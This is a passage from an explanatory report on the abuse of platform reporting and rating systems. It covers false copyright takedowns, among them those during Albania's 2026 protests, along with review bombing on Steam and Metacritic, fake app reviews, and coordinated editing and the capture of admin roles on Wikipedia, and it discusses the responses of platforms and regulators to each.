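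A few victims have won. Diebold, a maker of voting machines, paid $125,000 after sending notices to suppress leaked internal emails about flaws in its products. In 2015 a court awarded about $25,000 to the student journalist Oliver Hotham and his blog's host, Automattic, over a notice that removed an interview he had published. The man who sent it never appeared in court. In 2019 YouTube sued Christopher Brady, accusing him of sending false notices against people who made Minecraft videos and then demanding money to withdraw the notices, much as OBN charged to reverse bans he had caused. Brady apologised and agreed to pay $25,000. These sums would not cover a contested federal lawsuit, and a victim has no one to sue if the sender used a false name or lives beyond the reach of the courts.

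### Albania, August and September 2026

Protests began in Albania at the end of May 2026 against a €1.4 billion luxury resort planned for a protected stretch of coast. The project is linked to Jared Kushner, the US president's son-in-law. The protests became known as the Flamingo Revolution and grew into demands for the government to resign. BIRN (2026), a network of investigative journalists in the Balkans, reported that the struggle moved from the streets to social media, where a coordinated campaign targeted activists, journalists and opposition figures.

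Copyright complaints came first. CEETV's *Wave of Instagram account closures and restrictions in Albania* (2026) reports that in August people received complaints about photographs and videos of the protests they had posted, including material they said they had made themselves. Some of the posts came back after an appeal. Repro Uncensored's *Coordinated Digital Attacks Target Activists Documenting Albania's Flamingo Revolution*, a press release from a group that documents online censorship, describes accounts that received several copyright notices within minutes. People who lost an account and opened a new one received complaints there too.

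A protester can be wrong about copyright, because a video filmed at a demonstration may contain somebody else's song. But a stranger who claims to own the footage itself is almost certainly lying, and Meta could often have found that out by asking both sides for the original file.

Then, in roughly 24 hours around the night of 2 September, dozens of Instagram accounts connected with the protests went down. One belonged to Agron Shehaj, an MP who leads an opposition party. Estimates from protesters and politicians range from about 100 accounts to more than 200, but CEETV notes that nobody has independently established the total.

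Meta told BIRN on 4 September that it had removed some of the accounts incorrectly and had already restored some. The SafeJournalists Network's *Meta must urgently clarify recent restrictions affecting media and public-interest accounts* points out that Meta did not disclose how many accounts it had removed, what had caused the errors, or whether coordinated reports had played a part. InternetUA's *Meta блокує акаунти албанців, які протестують проти курорту, пов'язаного з зятем Трампа* (2026), which summarises reporting by Politico, says that some users regained access while others faced limits on live broadcasting and on working with other creators.

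It remains unproven that copyright notices brought down the accounts on 2 September. The complaints in August make it plausible, since strikes accumulate, but another kind of report or an automated check could also have closed so many accounts in one night. On 5 September the broadcaster Euronews Albania lost its Instagram account and the news outlet Citizens.al lost its Facebook page. SafeJournalists found no public evidence connecting either loss to the earlier ones. The European Federation of Journalists' *Social media platforms must protect media and public-interest accounts from coordinated manipulation* reports that other accounts suddenly gained thousands of apparently fake followers, and that similar tactics had previously affected independent media in Serbia.

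Activists and opposition politicians blamed the government. Prime Minister Edi Rama denied it and said the authorities lacked the technical capacity for such an operation, according to Babel, a Ukrainian news site. This is a weak defence, because filing a copyright complaint through a web form takes no special skill. The company behind the resort also denied any influence over Meta, although its representative said Meta was right to block "bot movements". None of this is evidence that the government or the company was involved, and CEETV found no public proof that the government, the ruling Socialist Party or any other identifiable political actor ordered or paid for the complaints.

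The best-known clue is a statement on 31 August by Martha Dimitratou, the director of Repro Uncensored, that in "at least one case" a person filing reports had admitted receiving $1,800 in cryptocurrency to take down several accounts. CEETV adds that the alleged complainant reportedly told an activist this. The public evidence is a second-hand account of what one unidentified person said, and it doesn't identify who paid. People who sell takedowns also have reasons to exaggerate, as OBN did. The claim is believable, given how many such services exist, but it concerns one seller and can't account for the whole wave.

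The evidence for a European Union inquiry is weaker still. Ora News' *1,800 dollarë për të mbyllur llogaritë* reported that the European Commission had opened an investigation into Meta over the suspensions, but other Albanian outlets' reports of the same development said that more than 30 members of the European Parliament had asked for one. Balkanweb's *Censurë si në kohën e diktaturës* reported that the European Democratic Party had earlier written to Meta for an explanation. The Commission does not appear to have announced an investigation. Its one recent decision on Meta's reporting tools, announced in *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, settled concerns it had raised in October 2025, long before the protests.

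Albanians had reason to suspect a political motive, because copyright complaints had removed criticism of the government before. Acromax, a company in Hamburg, held contracts with over 95% of Albanian television stations and could act against alleged infringements on its own initiative, according to the Global Anticorruption Blog's *Albanian Political Leaders Are Using Covert Tactics to Silence Anticorruption Watchdog Groups*. When a civic group illustrated a story about corruption with a clip from one of those stations, Acromax filed a complaint. *A German company is responsible for the deletion of videos* reports that Acromax had also worked for the governing party. Acromax apparently had authority to act for the stations, so requiring it to swear that it had authority would not have stopped it. The dispute was about whether quoting a few seconds of television news infringes copyright.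 Nobody appears to have linked the company to the complaints of 2026.

### How many notices are false

Programs send most copyright notices, and most notices have nothing to do with politics. In 2025 copyright owners asked Google Search to remove about 5 billion links, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"*. Google removed 54% of them and blocked another 35% that were not yet in its index from appearing in future results. Between January and June 2026, Bing received requests to remove 254.7 million links and accepted 99.71% of them, according to Microsoft. That is about 1.4 million links a day, too many for staff to read. Such a high acceptance rate may mean that the senders are accurate, or that Bing checks little beyond whether a request is complete.

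An older study suggests that Bing's low rejection rate is partly due to a lack of checking. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, examined a random sample from more than 108 million requests, nearly all of them to Google Search. In 4.2% of the sample, the link plainly did not lead to the work named in the notice, and 28.4% had some feature that cast doubt on their validity. If the 4.2% rate applied to Bing in early 2026, about 10.7 million of the requests it received would have been wrong, but it rejected only 0.7 million. The comparison is rough because it spans ten years and two companies, and the senders' software may have improved. Most of these errors also probably came from bad automated matching, not malice.

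Notices from individuals and small businesses were more likely to be doubtful. Urban and colleagues also studied notices to Google's image search, which came mainly from such senders, and had doubts about 70% of the requests. One person had sent more than half of the requests in the sample, but the researchers still had doubts about over a third of the rest.

YouTube publishes better evidence on deliberate abuse, because it separates the results by reporting tool. Anyone can use its web form. The Copyright Match Tool, which finds copies of a user's videos, is open to people who have submitted a valid request. Content ID compares every upload with reference files from large rights owners, and YouTube admits only companies that can show they need it and know how to manage it. The table gives the shares for 2021, from Plagiarism Today's *7 Takeaways from YouTube's Copyright Transparency Report*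 and TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals*, and the number of users, from YouTube.

| Tool | Who could use it | Abusive requests | Otherwise invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web form | Anyone | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| Copyright Match Tool | Over 2.5 million channels | 0.14% | 4.2% |
| Content ID | Over 9,000 partners | Under 1%, together with invalid claims | (included at left) |

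Honest mistakes were only slightly more common on the web form than in the Copyright Match Tool, but abuse was about 60 times as common. The tool requires one earlier valid request, which is easy to meet but seems to have kept out nearly everybody who meant harm. Part of the gap must come from attackers choosing the easiest route, though, and some would probably have met the requirement if YouTube had closed the web form. Closing it would also have shut out photographers and musicians making their first complaint, and 83.8% of web form requests ended in removal.

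The pattern continued in 2025, when YouTube's reviewers judged that more than 6% of web form requests were probably false claims of ownership. The form's rate of attempted abuse was still more than ten times that of the other removal tools combined. These figures count only the attempts that reviewers caught, so they are weak evidence of how often false notices succeed.

Counter-notices give a second estimate. According to Google's *Transparency Report*, in the second half of 2023 uploaders contested over 7% of removal requests from the web form and fewer than 2% of those from two of the restricted tools. They disputed fewer than 1% of Content ID claims, but won over 65% of those disputes. YouTube has treated the low dispute rate as a sign that errors are rare. The EFF, a digital rights group, replies that creators depend on YouTube for their living and feel pressure not to dispute claims.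 The high success rate partly supports the EFF, since people seem to dispute mainly when they are confident of winning.

Restricting access to Content ID also makes that access more valuable to abusers. In 2021, US prosecutors charged two men with falsely claiming the rights to more than 50,000 songs and collecting over $20 million in royalties from YouTube. They had got access to Content ID through an intermediary company that was already a trusted partner. Abusers of the web form can get a video removed, but these two left thousands of videos online and took the income from them for years, which gave the victims less reason to notice.

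In November 2023, Google sued two men in Vietnam under section 512(f), alleging that they had opened at least 65 Google accounts and sent thousands of fraudulent notices against more than 117,000 web addresses. According to Google, they wanted to remove rival sellers of printed T-shirts from search results. These Sybil accounts would have let the men carry on after Google blocked one, and would have made a single sender look like many unrelated copyright owners. The men would not have needed the accounts to inflate the number of reports, as in a mass-reporting campaign, because one notice can be enough to remove a link.

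### The European Union's rules

The Digital Services Act covers all illegal content, including copyright infringement, and puts more duties on both the platform and the sender. Under Article 16, a notice should explain why the content is illegal, say exactly where it is, and normally give the sender's name and email address. A notice counts as giving the platform knowledge of illegal content, and so exposes it to liability, only if a careful platform could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. This weakens the incentive to remove first, because a platform can in principle safely keep a post when the claim against it is debatable. The platform must also decide on the notice in a timely, diligent and objective way, and tell the sender the outcome.

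Meta's new commitments show how hard it is to decide how much effort filing a notice should take. Meta will fill in some details for logged-in users and let them pick a category such as fraud instead of writing a legal explanation, The Brussels Times reports. It will also stop suggesting that users consult a lawyer before they file, a message that deters honest people more than those hired to file notices. But a category gives reviewers less to check than a written explanation, and they can often identify a bad notice by its false explanation.

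Article 22 creates trusted flaggers, organisations whose notices a platform must handle first. A national regulator grants the status to organisations that have relevant expertise and are independent of the platforms, and they must publish a report on their notices every year. If a trusted flagger sends many inaccurate notices, the platform passes the evidence to the regulator, which can suspend or withdraw the status. When Germany's regulator approved its first trusted flagger, REspect!, in October 2024, critics called it censorship. The platform still decides what to do about each notice, but under time pressure it may well come to approve trusted flaggers' notices by default. Vetting does seem to reduce abuse, judging by the YouTube figures, though the Content ID fraud suggests that vetted senders still need ongoing checks.

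Article 23 requires a platform, after a warning, to stop processing notices for a reasonable period from anyone who frequently submits "manifestly unfounded" ones. The platform has to consider how many such notices the person sent, their share of all the person's notices, how serious the consequences were and, where possible, what the person intended. US law has no equivalent duty. The words "manifestly" and "frequently" weaken the rule. A notice is manifestly unfounded if a layperson could see the fault without any analysis, but a stranger's claim to own a protest video does not look absurd on its face. To establish that someone frequently submits such notices, the platform must be able to tell that they come from one sender, which would be difficult if the sender used 65 accounts.

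Platforms must publish how many suspensions they impose under Article 23, with separate counts for people who post illegal content and people who send unfounded notices. Google publishes its counts in the *EU DSA Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025), which covers services from Search to YouTube. Suspension counts are a poor measure of abuse, because a low count could mean either that few people send false notices or that the platform rarely recognises them. The counts also miss senders who switch accounts before they are warned.

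None of these duties helped the Albanians directly, because Albania is only a candidate for EU membership. The European Federation of Journalists points to another EU law, the European Media Freedom Act, as a benchmark. It requires very large platforms to give qualifying media outlets reasons and a chance to respond before restricting them. This would have helped Euronews Albania more than the activists, most of whom are not media outlets. The requirement applies to decisions made under a platform's own terms, so it may not cover removals for copyright infringement.

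### The Take It Down Act

The United States has since extended notice and takedown to intimate images. The Take It Down Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to publish such images, including realistic AI fakes, without the consent of the person shown. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a removal process. They must now remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can seek penalties of over $50,000 per violation.

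Victims have a strong case for speed, because strangers can copy an image many times in a day and no later ruling will undo that. Critics object to the missing safeguards. A request needs only a signature, contact details, the location of the image and a brief statement that the sender believes in good faith that it is non-consensual. The act requires no oath, has no equivalent of section 512(f), and gives users no counter-notice to contest a removal. It protects a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith, while a platform that wrongly keeps an unlawful one faces FTC enforcement. As under copyright law, platforms therefore risk less by removing an image than by keeping it, and the act adds a deadline.

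The EFF and the Center for Democracy and Technology, another digital rights group, warned that people would use the process against lawful posts, such as consensual adult material, journalism and satire. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which campaigns for victims of image abuse, supported making the conduct a crime but opposed the removal process for similar reasons. In March 2025, President Trump told Congress that he would use the bill for himself too, which gave the critics an argument.

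The danger to political speech is probably smaller than with copyright, because a reviewer can see that a protest video contains no intimate image but cannot tell by looking who owns the footage. Adult performers are more exposed, since their pictures are intimate images and a reviewer cannot see whether they consented. They already lose accounts to false flags, and a false request under the act would add a legal deadline. A small platform without night or weekend staff may also find it safer to remove everything on request than to use part of the 48 hours for a review.

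The removal duty has been in force for little more than six months, and there appears to be no public data yet on how many requests were false or how many lawful images were removed. The act doesn't require platforms to publish these figures or to tell users why an image was removed, so people who lose a lawful post may never learn that anyone complained.

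## Review bombing on Steam and other rating sites

Review bombing is a sudden, organised surge of ratings meant to move a public score. Unlike with most false takedown notices, anyone can watch the score fall and read the reviews responsible. The reviewers often use their own accounts and mean what they write, so a bombing can be hard to tell from ordinary criticism.

The best data come from Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, which the American company Valve runs. Steam reviewers either recommend a game or do not. The game's score depends on the share who recommend it, which Steam turns into a label such as "Very Positive" (from 80%) or "Mixed" (from 40%).

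### How common bombings are

Ribeiro (2026), in the Brazilian master's dissertation *Defusing the Bomb*, collected data on 157,825 Steam games and more than 103 million reviews. He defines a bombing as a coordinated surge of negative reviews, posted within a short time to influence a game's reputation rather than to describe what it is like to play. Review data do not reveal coordination or intent, so Ribeiro started with 118 games on which Valve had marked a period of "off-topic" reviews. He read the reviews from those periods and dropped 29 games. Sixteen had mostly positive surges, apparently meant to inflate the score, seven showed no consistent off-topic complaint, four had implausibly long marked periods, and two had too few reviews to analyse.

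That left 89 games with one bombing each, or about one in 940 of the games that had any reviews. The marked periods contain 292,916 reviews, 0.3% of the total. (The dissertation's abstract speaks of 11.8 million bombing reviews, but that is every review the 89 games ever received.)

Review bombings are probably more common than Ribeiro's data indicate. Valve said it dealt with 44 in 2019, according to Rock Paper Shotgun's *Valve say they addressed 44 "review bombs" on Steam last year*, whereas Ribeiro's data show nine for that year. Repeat bombings of the same game, or games no longer on Steam, might explain part of the gap.

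The participants were mostly established players. The median reviewer during a bombing had played the game for about 125 hours, against 100 hours at other times, and only about 10% of the 260,439 participants took part in more than one bombing. Steam makes fake accounts expensive, because a review counts towards the score only if the account bought the game on Steam. Attacking a $30 game with ten fake accounts would cost $300. But this rule does not prevent review bombing by large numbers of real owners.

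Poor quality at launch rarely explains a bombing, since 87.6% of them began more than a year after the game came out. To find the causes, Ribeiro used software that groups reviews with similar meanings. Accusations of fraud and demands for refunds made up about 75% of the negative reviews it could classify, but the reviewers often had another, underlying grievance. For example, one Russian reviewer of Euro Truck Simulator 2 wanted a refund because of the developer's politics. The number of bombings rose from 11 in 2021 to 38 in 2022, when several developers took public positions on the war in Ukraine. In other campaigns, Chinese players objected to how strategy games drew China's territory, and players were angry that new Metro and Borderlands games would be sold only in a rival shop.

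Some review bombers recommended the games they were attacking. When an update to Total War: ROME II made female generals more common, players posted misogynistic complaints as positive reviews. Ribeiro thinks people do this to avoid detection. A filter that checked only negative reviews would miss these complaints, but positive reviews also raise a game's score, which bombers usually want to lower.

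### How far and how long scores move

Ribeiro measured how long the marked periods lasted, usually between 10 and 100 days, but not how long the scores took to recover. Suppose a game has 10,000 reviews, 90% of them positive, and a campaign adds 1,000 negative ones. Its lifetime score drops to 82%. Steam's separate score for the past 30 days recovers a month after the campaign ends, but the lifetime score takes far longer. If 90% of new reviews are positive, the game needs another 79,000 to get back to 89%.

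Many real bombings are much smaller than this relative to the game's total reviews. In 40% of Ribeiro's cases, the marked period held less than 1% of the game's reviews, so those reviews could not have moved the lifetime score by one percentage point. By contrast, Feed the Cups received 7,752 reviews in about a month, nearly 60% of its total.

A fall in the score can also make a game harder to find. According to Steamworks' *User Reviews*, Valve's guidance for developers, Steam is less likely to feature a game whose score falls below 40%. The game in the example would need more than 12,500 negative reviews to fall that far, but a new game with 100 reviews and the same 90% score would need only about 125. Valve also says in the guidance that it has not seen a correlation between bombings and purchases, but it gives no figures, and the claim appears in a passage meant to reassure developers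 under attack.

### Protest and manipulation

Metacritic, which collects scores from critics and the public, lets people rate a game without buying it. After the horror game The Last of Us Part II came out in June 2020, its user score fell below 5 out of 10 within days and later settled at 5.7. Opponents disliked its treatment of the previous game's hero, its two female leads and its LGBTQ romance.

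For *Ideology-driven polarisation in online ratings*, Cantone (2023) collected 65,466 reviews of the game and analysed the 51,120 in English. He drew up word lists for four themes and labelled each review with every theme whose words it contained. To extend a list, he looked through the most frequent words in the reviews that contained none of its words, and repeated this until he found no more related words. One theme, which he calls "meta-opinion", covers remarks about whether other people's judgements are honest, such as claims that critics are biased or that negative reviewers are bigots.

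| Theme | Share of English reviews | Average score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 14% | 3.05 |
| LGBTQ people | 10% | 4.20 |
| Other people's opinions | 39% | 5.93 |
| Technical and artistic details | 71% | 5.06 |

Cantone found little sign of mass fakery. Checks for near-identical usernames, copied text and meaningless repetition picked out 1,722 suspicious reviews, less than 4% of the total, though Metacritic may already have deleted others. About 79% of the reviewers had never rated anything else on the site. This could suggest Sybil accounts, but the share was similar among the game's attackers and defenders, and Cantone thinks most of them were real people drawn in by the dispute.

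A second wave of reviewers defended the game by giving it very high scores to cancel out the low ones. Some admitted it did not deserve a 10. This counter-bombing raised the average without making it more informative. If everyone gave either 0 or 10, an average of 5.7 would mean that 57% gave the game a 10 and 43% gave it a 0, and nobody would have rated it slightly above average.

Cantone mainly argues that many of the hostile reviews expressed values, so treating them as misinformation misunderstands them. A fact-checker can test whether a game crashes, but not whether its story is immoral. His word lists support this argument only roughly, because they show what people wrote about, not whether they were sincere. Almost two-thirds of the reviews that mentioned technical details still gave extreme scores, and the hostile reviews became more technical over time. Cantone suspects that some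 bombers were hiding their motives to sound more credible. If so, a site that excluded moral judgements would encourage them to disguise their objections as technical complaints, such as complaints about the graphics.

Whether a surge of reviews is manipulation depends more on its effect on the score than on how angry or organised the reviewers are. Buyers use the score to judge whether they will like a game. A campaign misleads them if people vote repeatedly, rate a game they haven't played, or give a score they don't believe. By that test, a defender who gave The Last of Us Part II an insincere 10 manipulated the score as much as an attacker who gave it an insincere 0.

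The 2024 review bombing of Helldivers 2 is a good example of legitimate protest. After Sony announced that players would have to link their games to a PlayStation Network account, players posted over 200,000 negative reviews within days, and Sony reversed the policy. The campaign was meant to put pressure on the company, but the complaint was true and relevant to anyone thinking of buying the game.

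The bombing of Baldur's Gate 3 is much harder to defend, because the reviews gave buyers no information about the game. PCGamesN's *Valve changes how Steam's user reviews work, seemingly to counter review bombing* describes how players, most of them Chinese, were angry that Black Myth: Wukong had lost a major award to Astro Bot. Steam doesn't sell Astro Bot, so they attacked Baldur's Gate 3 because the head of its studio had announced the winner.

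The War Thunder case falls between the two. In 2023 its players protested against changes that made some items harder to get without paying. One reviewer told the developer, "i just need YOU to lose." The motive was hostile, but a buyer would want to know about the prices. Valve still marked 44 days of reviews as off-topic. The episode produced about 100,000 reviews, a third of those Ribeiro counts as bombing, so his totals may include a good deal of legitimate protest.

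### Valve's off-topic rule

Until 2019, Valve relied on charts of each game's reviews over time, which made review bombing visible but still counted it in the game's score, according to Kotaku Australia. In March 2019, Valve announced that it would start excluding off-topic review bombs from scores. Shacknews' *Valve to remove off-topic review bombs from Steam scores* quotes Valve's description of the process.

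Software monitors every game on Steam for unusual review activity in close to real time and alerts a team at Valve, without identifying the cause. The team investigates and decides whether the surge is about something unrelated to whether future buyers are likely to enjoy the game. If it is, they mark the period, tell the developer and exclude every review posted in that period from the score, whether positive or negative. The reviews stay on the site, and users can change a setting to include them in the score they see.

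Ribeiro's attempt to detect bombings by software alone suggests why Valve needs people for the second step. He divided the histories of the 89 games into 30-day windows and discarded those with less than 10% negative reviews. He then trained a program on features such as the share of negative reviews and how much their topics differed from those of the game's usual reviews. The best version found 69% of the windows that contained a bombing, and 68% of its alarms were correct. It wrongly flagged only about 1% of ordinary windows, but if 20,000 games had to be checked in a month, that rate would produce about 200 false alarms. Even in 2022, the busiest year in Ribeiro's data, there were only about three bombings a month.

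Valve's staff still have to decide what buyers care about, and some of their choices are debatable. PC Gamer's *Valve takes steps against Steam review bombs* reports that complaints about licence terms and DRM, the software that restricts copying, count as off-topic. Yet DRM can stop a paying customer from playing. That decision is also hard to reconcile with Valve's current guidance, which tells developers that reviews about their business practices are "all valid feedback". Valve earns a commission on the games it sells, so it has a financial interest in how these disputes end.

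Valve's rule excludes all reviews posted during a marked period from a game's score, including honest ones. The Next Web's *Valve warns of collateral damage in campaign against Steam review bombs* (2019) raised this objection as soon as Valve announced the rule. Valve replied that its staff could not read every review, and that leaving out a short period would make little difference to the overall score.

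Ribeiro's data suggest that many people are affected. About 43% of the reviews in the marked periods were positive, and most of those his software could classify were just about gameplay or how fun the game was. Some may have been counter-bombing, but many were probably ordinary reviews. Valve is right that losing them usually barely changes the score, because similar players post before and after the bombing. The harm is greater if the game itself changes. If a developer releases a faulty update in the middle of a 44-day marked period, the score will exclude any complaints players post about it before the period ends.

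The rule was still in force in 2026. If Valve's moderators decide that a single review is off-topic, they make it less visible but still count it towards the score, whereas reviews in a bombing stay readable but do not count. This makes some sense, as one irrelevant review barely moves a score but can waste a reader's time. On Steamworks, Valve also advises developers to contact it if a bombing is affecting their score, so the process no longer depends only on software to detect bombings.

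In 2025 Valve began showing users a score based on reviews in their own language, with an option to switch back to the overall score. This can confine a review bombing by Chinese players to the score that other Chinese players see. It also helps when the complaint is about a bad translation, which matters only to people who read that language. But an irrelevant campaign now carries more weight in the score Chinese buyers see. PCGamesN also points out that review bombers could respond by writing in English.

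Neither change has ended review bombing. In November, Milburn (2026) reported on a dispute involving a popular streamer over add-on content for Dead by Daylight, in *Dead by Daylight and TheBurntPeanut DLC Controversy Exposes the Growing Power*.

### Fake reviews and slow filters

Fake reviews, unlike protest reviews, have no claim to be heard once a site identifies them, but identifying them can take months. Gu, Cao and Fang (2026), in *Review Manipulation and Filtering on Digital Platforms*, studied 40,570 apps in Apple's Chinese App Store between November 2018 and October 2019. Apple filtered out about 10% of the apps' 58 million reviews. The researchers classed 86% of the filtered reviews, or roughly five million, as manipulated.

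When an app's fake five-star reviews doubled, the app rose by about 82 places in the rankings within a week. Doubling its fake one-star reviews was also associated with a rise of 68 places. Gu and colleagues suggest that readers recognised many of the fake negative reviews and ignored them, while the extra reviews made the app more visible. The fake praise was harder to spot because it read much like genuine praise. The effects were weaker for paid apps and for apps other than games, where people probably choose more carefully.

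These results don't prove that a fake one-star review helps its target. Rivals may prefer to attack apps that are already climbing, and developers who buy five-star reviews may pay for other promotion in the same week.

After about a month the effect on rankings turned negative, as Apple gradually removed the fake reviews. The distortion could take up to six months to disappear. In their summary, the researchers attribute half a year of distorted rankings to "one single fake review", but they estimated the effect of doubling an app's fake reviews, and one more would make little difference to an app that already has a thousand.

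### Delaying, hiding, excluding and labelling

A site can also delay user reviews. After the bombing of The Last of Us Part II, Metacritic introduced a 36-hour wait between a game's release and the first user reviews. This gives people time to play before they rate, but it leaves the earliest buyers without user scores. It would have done little on Steam, where nearly nine in ten of the bombings in Ribeiro's data began more than a year after release.

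Hiding reviews is a better response to fake reviews than to sincere protests. A site that hides sincere complaints can appear to side with the company, and Cantone warns that acting too early may seem to confirm the bombers' suspicions of bias. Hiding fake reviews may also reduce trust in the site. Ananthakrishnan, Li and Smith, who ran experiments and analysed data from the review site Yelp, reported in 2020 that consumers trusted a site more when it displayed fraudulent reviews alongside genuine ones than when it removed them.

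Yelp and the travel site TripAdvisor have publicly named businesses that cheat. Since 2012 Yelp has placed alerts, normally for 90 days, on the pages of businesses it catches trying to buy reviews, and TripAdvisor has used red warning notices for a similar purpose. Unlike quietly deleting a fake review, an alert warns customers immediately and gives the business a reason not to try again.

An enemy could buy fake praise for a business to get it punished, much as attackers in Serbia appear to have used fake followers against student activists. Yelp based its first alerts on undercover work by staff who answered advertisements from businesses offering to pay for reviews. Such an offer is much stronger evidence against the owner than a burst of suspicious five-star ratings.

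When Valve excludes a surge of reviews from a game's score, it leaves the reviews readable. This is a reasonable compromise for sincere but irrelevant protests, because buyers can read the reviews and disagree with the decision. It works poorly against fake reviews, which can still mislead readers, and it fails when staff misjudge what is relevant. Using a median or capping each reviewer's influence would avoid that judgement, but would also weaken a justified protest.

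Cantone proposes letting experienced users act as jurors, whose verdicts would help decide how much each review counts. The site would choose which reviews each juror saw, so a group could not send its members to vote down reviews it disliked. He also suggests collecting ratings before release and keeping them separate from later ones. A rush of new accounts would look more suspicious before release than after it, when publicity brings in many real newcomers. Cantone did not test either proposal.

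## Coordinated editing and source ratings on Wikipedia

Valve's staff decide whether a wave of reviews on Steam counts, but Wikipedia leaves almost all such decisions to volunteers. A reader who thinks an article is wrong can usually change it immediately, and other volunteers, known as editors, then decide whether the change stays. The Wikimedia Foundation, the American charity that runs the site, rarely intervenes in what articles say. A group that wants to distort an article therefore has to outlast or outnumber the editors who disagree, or gain the power to settle disagreements.

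### How editors defend an article

Wikipedia's basic defence is reverting edits. The site keeps every earlier version of an article, so any editor can undo a change within seconds. Volunteers have written software to help. PEN America, a writers' organisation, lists some of these tools, including ClueBot NG, which reverts vandalism automatically, and Huggle, which helps people find bad edits quickly.

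When editors repeatedly undo, or "revert", each other's changes, Wikipedia calls it an edit war. To stop edit wars, the site normally forbids each editor to make more than three reverts on the same page within 24 hours. This limit restrains one stubborn editor but favours groups, since three friends can make nine reverts in that time while a lone opponent can make only three.

Administrators can also protect a page, restricting who may edit it, at several levels set out in Wikipedia's protection policy. Under "pending changes", edits by newcomers stay hidden from most readers until a reviewer approves them. Semi-protection prevents newcomers from editing, and "extended confirmed" protection admits only accounts that are at least 30 days old and have made more than 500 edits. The 500-edit rule makes Sybil accounts slow to prepare, but trivial edits, such as correcting a comma, count toward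 the total. The rule also keeps out honest people. The World Jewish Congress has complained that many Israelis cannot edit articles on subjects they know well.

English Wikipedia has about 800 administrators, chosen by other editors, who can block accounts and protect or delete pages. Editors who suspect Sybil accounts, which Wikipedians call sockpuppets, can request an investigation. A few trusted volunteers, called checkusers, can then see the accounts' IP addresses and compare them with how the accounts behave. This is much less useful against real people who have agreed on a plan in a private chat. Wikipedia also forbids canvassing, which means alerting selected people to a discussion in order to sway it. Discussions are supposed to be decided by the quality of the arguments, but ten reasonable-sounding recruits can still change the outcome.

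The Arbitration Committee, a panel of 15 elected editors, handles disputes that others have failed to settle. It can ban people from a topic or from the whole site. It judges editors' behaviour and generally does not rule on the content of articles, which the historian Shira Klein considers a serious flaw. Klein had co-written a study of distorted Holocaust history on Wikipedia, and in 2023 the committee banned two editors from that topic. Chapman University's *Ruling on Wikipedia’s Distortion of Holocaust History Lacks Depth* quotes her summary of the message: "there's no problem with falsifying the past; just be nice about it." The committee has reason to be restrained, because 15 volunteers with the power to rule on historical truth would be an obvious target for anyone who wanted to rewrite history.

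### The Croatian Wikipedia

Administrators distorted articles on the Croatian Wikipedia. The Record's *Wikimedia bans admin of Wikipedia Croatia for pushing radical right agendas* reports that the Wikimedia Foundation concluded that a group had de facto control of the edition from 2011 to 2020. The group's members were apparently "real-life friends, ideological sympathisers, and political allies".

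The Foundation published its assessment, by an anonymous outside expert, in June 2021. *Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021), an article in Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper The Signpost, summarises the findings. The administrators played down the war crimes convictions of Croatians who had fought in the Yugoslav wars, relied on biased sources, and wrote sympathetically about the Independent State of Croatia, a Nazi puppet state. An editor who later helped to remove Kubura, the administrators' leader, said Kubura had an "army of socks" and described "draconian crackdowns on dissent". The administrators could use sockpuppet accounts to create the appearance of agreement and block editors who disagreed.

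Outside attackers need someone else to decide in their favour, as the Bolivian network that filed false reports on Facebook needed Meta to believe them. The Croatian administrators made the decisions themselves, and in Wikipedia's records a block on an honest critic looks much like a block on a vandal. The usual defences would also have helped the administrators. An edit-count rule would have admitted their old accounts, which had long editing histories, and excluded new critics. Blocked editors who appealed locally had to appeal to the same small group.

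The edition's size made it easier to capture. Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian Wikipedia all split from a shared Serbo-Croatian edition from 2003 onwards, although speakers can generally understand all of them. According to Smallbones, the assessor found that editors then sorted themselves by political outlook, and the new editions lost the variety of opinion that normally keeps articles balanced. Critics could leave for a neighbouring edition, and each departure left the administrators with less opposition. Departures can entrench the winning side whether or not it is right. English Wikipedia's articles also became firmer about pseudoscience over the years because editors who wanted gentler treatment of fringe theories lost arguments and left.

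Editors had been complaining about Croatian Wikipedia since about 2007, and the press since 2010. Complaints about a whole edition went through public discussion on a site that serves all the Wikipedias, a system the assessor concluded had evidently failed. It eventually led to a global ban on Kubura in November 2020. The Record attributes the ban to the Foundation's investigation, but that investigation began only in February 2021, so most of the credit belongs to volunteers. Jan Eissfeldt, the Foundation's head of trust and safety, admitted that the Foundation "did not adequately understand some of the unique risks".

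The assessor recommended that the Croatian edition rebuild its governance with outside help, choose administrators jointly with the neighbouring editions, and consider merging back into the Serbo-Croatian edition. The first two measures would bring in people whom a local clique had not selected. He also warned that the banned administrators might return under new names and try again.

The Foundation moved much faster over Chinese Wikipedia. In September 2021 it banned seven people from mainland China from all its sites and removed the powers of 12 others, four of whom were among the ten most active administrators. European-Security's *Pro-Kremlin Disinformation Outlets Referenced by Hundreds of Wikipedia Articles* calls the case an infiltration and says the Foundation investigated for nearly a year. An outside authority can end a capture that local volunteers cannot. But governments and lobby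 groups can also put pressure on that authority, as the dispute over Israel and Palestine shows.

### Israel and Palestine

Both sides of the Israeli-Palestinian conflict have organised campaigns on Wikipedia. In 2008 the website The Electronic Intifada published leaked emails from CAMERA, a pro-Israel media watchdog. The emails contained a proposal that sympathetic editors pretend to be interested in other subjects until they became administrators, then use their powers against pro-Palestinian editors. This was a plan for the kind of capture that later happened on Croatian Wikipedia. English Wikipedia banned at least five people over it. In 2010 two Israeli groups ran courses in editing from a Zionist point of view, and the chairman of a Palestinian journalists' association called on Palestinian institutions to respond in kind.

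Editing and canvassing both rose sharply after Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023. In a January 2024 motion on its noticeboard, Wikipedia's Arbitration Committee found that one or more banned editors had been canvassing discussions since at least October 2023 and asking others to make edits for them "to promote a pro-Israel point of view". On the other side, volunteers from a coalition called Tech for Palestine used the chat service Discord to list articles they wanted to change and to share instructional videos. One investigation conservatively estimated that the group made 260 edits to 114 articles. Jewish Journal's *Wikipedia’s Supreme Court Bans Two Editors for Offsite Misconduct* (2025) reports that the committee banned two people from the site in April 2025 after reviewing a 244-page dossier on the Discord channel.

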